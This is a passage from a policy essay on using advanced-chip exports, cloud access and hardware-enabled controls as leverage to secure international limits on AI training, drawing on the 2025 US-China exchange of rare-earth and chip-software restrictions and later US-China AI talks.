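Chips give the supplier more leverage, but it works slowly. Suppose a country starts a forbidden four-month training run on chips it already owns, and the supplier stops deliveries on the first day. If the world's computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, the country's share of it will fall by about a quarter before the run ends. Its chips will work as fast as before, so the embargo will punish the breach but won't stop the run.

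Governments may also be reluctant to interfere with installed chips. Holland & Knight (2026) quote American guidance that, until further notice, data-centre operators acting in good faith need not stop using or servicing the chips they already have.

A cloud provider could stop the same training run within minutes of discovering it. This could provide a lot of leverage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The American rule on rentals that took effect in November threatens much of this supply. Washington could offer licences in return for limits on AI, but it would lose this leverage if it refused to license any rentals.

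The ease of withdrawing cloud services also makes them less attractive. Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that countries seeking technological independence may not want a benefit that makes them dependent on the giver. A government would take a considerable risk by running its hospitals on computers that a foreign official could switch off.

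Chips with built-in controls might be a compromise. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new digital certificate. The buyer would keep the hardware on its own territory, while the supplier could still act on a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests such mechanisms could also let buyers prove they are obeying their export licences. But the buyer would have to trust the supplier not to withhold certificates in an unrelated dispute. Sharing control among several countries would help only if no single country could stop the chips on its own.

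### The exchange of mid-2025

The United States and China traded access to each other's chokepoints in the summer of 2025, but limits on AI were not part of the trade. China had begun requiring licences to export heavy rare earths that April. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May but soon accused each other of breaking it. Rare-earth exports were still restricted, so the United States retaliated. Siemens received a letter on 23 May restricting sales of chip-design software to China, Verdict reports, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. The United States also suspended export licences for the C919's engines and restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics.

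Negotiators reached a deal in London on 8 and 9 June, according to Asia Times. The United States agreed to lift its new restrictions if China first sped up its mineral approvals, The Spokesman-Review reported. On 2 July the Commerce Department told Synopsys that it could resume sales, according to OODA Loop's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*. Engine sales resumed around the same time.

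| Product | March 2025 | Early June 2025 | Late July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's heavy rare earths and magnets containing them | No special licence | Licences scarce | More licences granted, but still required |
| American chip-design software | On sale | Suspended | On sale |
| Engines for the C919 | On sale | Suspended | On sale |

Both countries recovered supplies they had recently lost, but the United States did not recover its old terms. Sanderson expects China to keep its licensing system rather than concede it in the trade war. The United States also kept its older controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The newest restrictions therefore mostly cancelled each other out, with a small lasting gain for China.

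The American measures may still have helped restart rare earth shipments. The London deal came less than three weeks after the letter to Siemens, and the three main software suppliers held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to Reuters' *US lifts chip software, ethane curbs as China trade war eases* (2025). The fear of damage probably mattered more than actual damage. Jennings, in *China-US jet engine deal to boost C919 production, Comac’s EU market ambitions*, notes that nobody had reported a major disruption at Comac's Shanghai factory. But China also wanted to preserve the tariff truce, so it might have granted the licences anyway.

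Securing restraint in AI would be harder than this exchange. Each side could see within weeks whether the other had resumed shipments, and could stop its own again if not. A limit on training would require a country to go for years without something it wanted, and to let others check that it was complying. Chokepoints that cancel each other out could still help to stabilise such an agreement, because either side could punish a breach.

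### Countries that build their own supply

China has shown limited interest in becoming a long-term customer. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the Trump administration's plan to keep China dependent on American AI technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. After China held up imports of the H200, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the US offer of the chip an "olive branch" that China had not taken up, according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026).

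Belfield replies that export controls already encourage China to replace foreign suppliers, while an agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. That is a fair answer, but it does not make the access more valuable to China. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his plan unless China became a member.

Very large sales could also leave the supplier with little to withhold. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that the January rule could allow sales of up to 2 million H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these chips would equal roughly 70 percent of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms already have. Smaller annual allowances would preserve more leverage.

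The bargain looks more promising for countries that have no prospect of making advanced chips themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends using chips to strike deals with geopolitical "swing states". Such deals will become harder once Huawei has enough chips to export, because it could offer them without the same conditions.

### Agreement among suppliers

The United States cannot make this offer alone, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in chip production. Any of the five governments could interrupt deliveries. If each had a 95 percent chance of keeping supplies open in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. A country that needed 80 percent confidence would reject the offer.

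Suppliers could improve those odds by deciding together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared list of restricted countries, which would work as an international export licence. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members, and these would also reassure allies that dislike American pressure over ASML. But no procedure can bind a chipmaking country forever, because it can always resume making unrestricted chips.

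### Competition from free models

Free models reduce the value of access to closed ones. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, so some forms of benefit-sharing may be redundant. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China was using open-source AI to court other countries while it held talks with the United States.

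Suppliers can respond by offering computing power, which a country needs whichever model it runs. They can also offer early access to the strongest models for finding and fixing software flaws, where a few months' head start matters. These offers might make the agreement attractive to a country that already uses Chinese models, but they would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model. China would have to be a member of any agreement meant to prevent that, not just a target of export controls.

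### Trust after coercion

Using chips as leverage in trade disputes makes it harder to offer them credibly in a safety agreement. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). American officials have since disagreed openly about how strict to be on chip exports. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and said it departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. This would give a buyer reason to doubt that its supply depended only on following AI rules.

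Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that safety talks should stay separate from the economic contest. She cites a warning from a social media account linked to Chinese state television that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Goldstein and Salib take nearly the opposite view, since their plan depends on an economic threat.

The United States and China have so far kept AI safety separate from chip controls. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said that chip controls had not come up (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and again left out chip controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system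 to China*).

It makes sense to handle incident alerts separately, because they demand little and help both sides. For burdensome limits on training, however, China may want something substantial in return. If that includes chips, the agreement should specify which breaches would stop deliveries and who would decide, so that neither side could use deliveries as leverage in an unrelated dispute. On 20 November Trump said the United States was discussing "a very comprehensive deal" with China but gave no terms, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). If that deal made chip licences depend on tariffs as well as AI limits, a tariff dispute could end the limits that China had accepted in return for chips.
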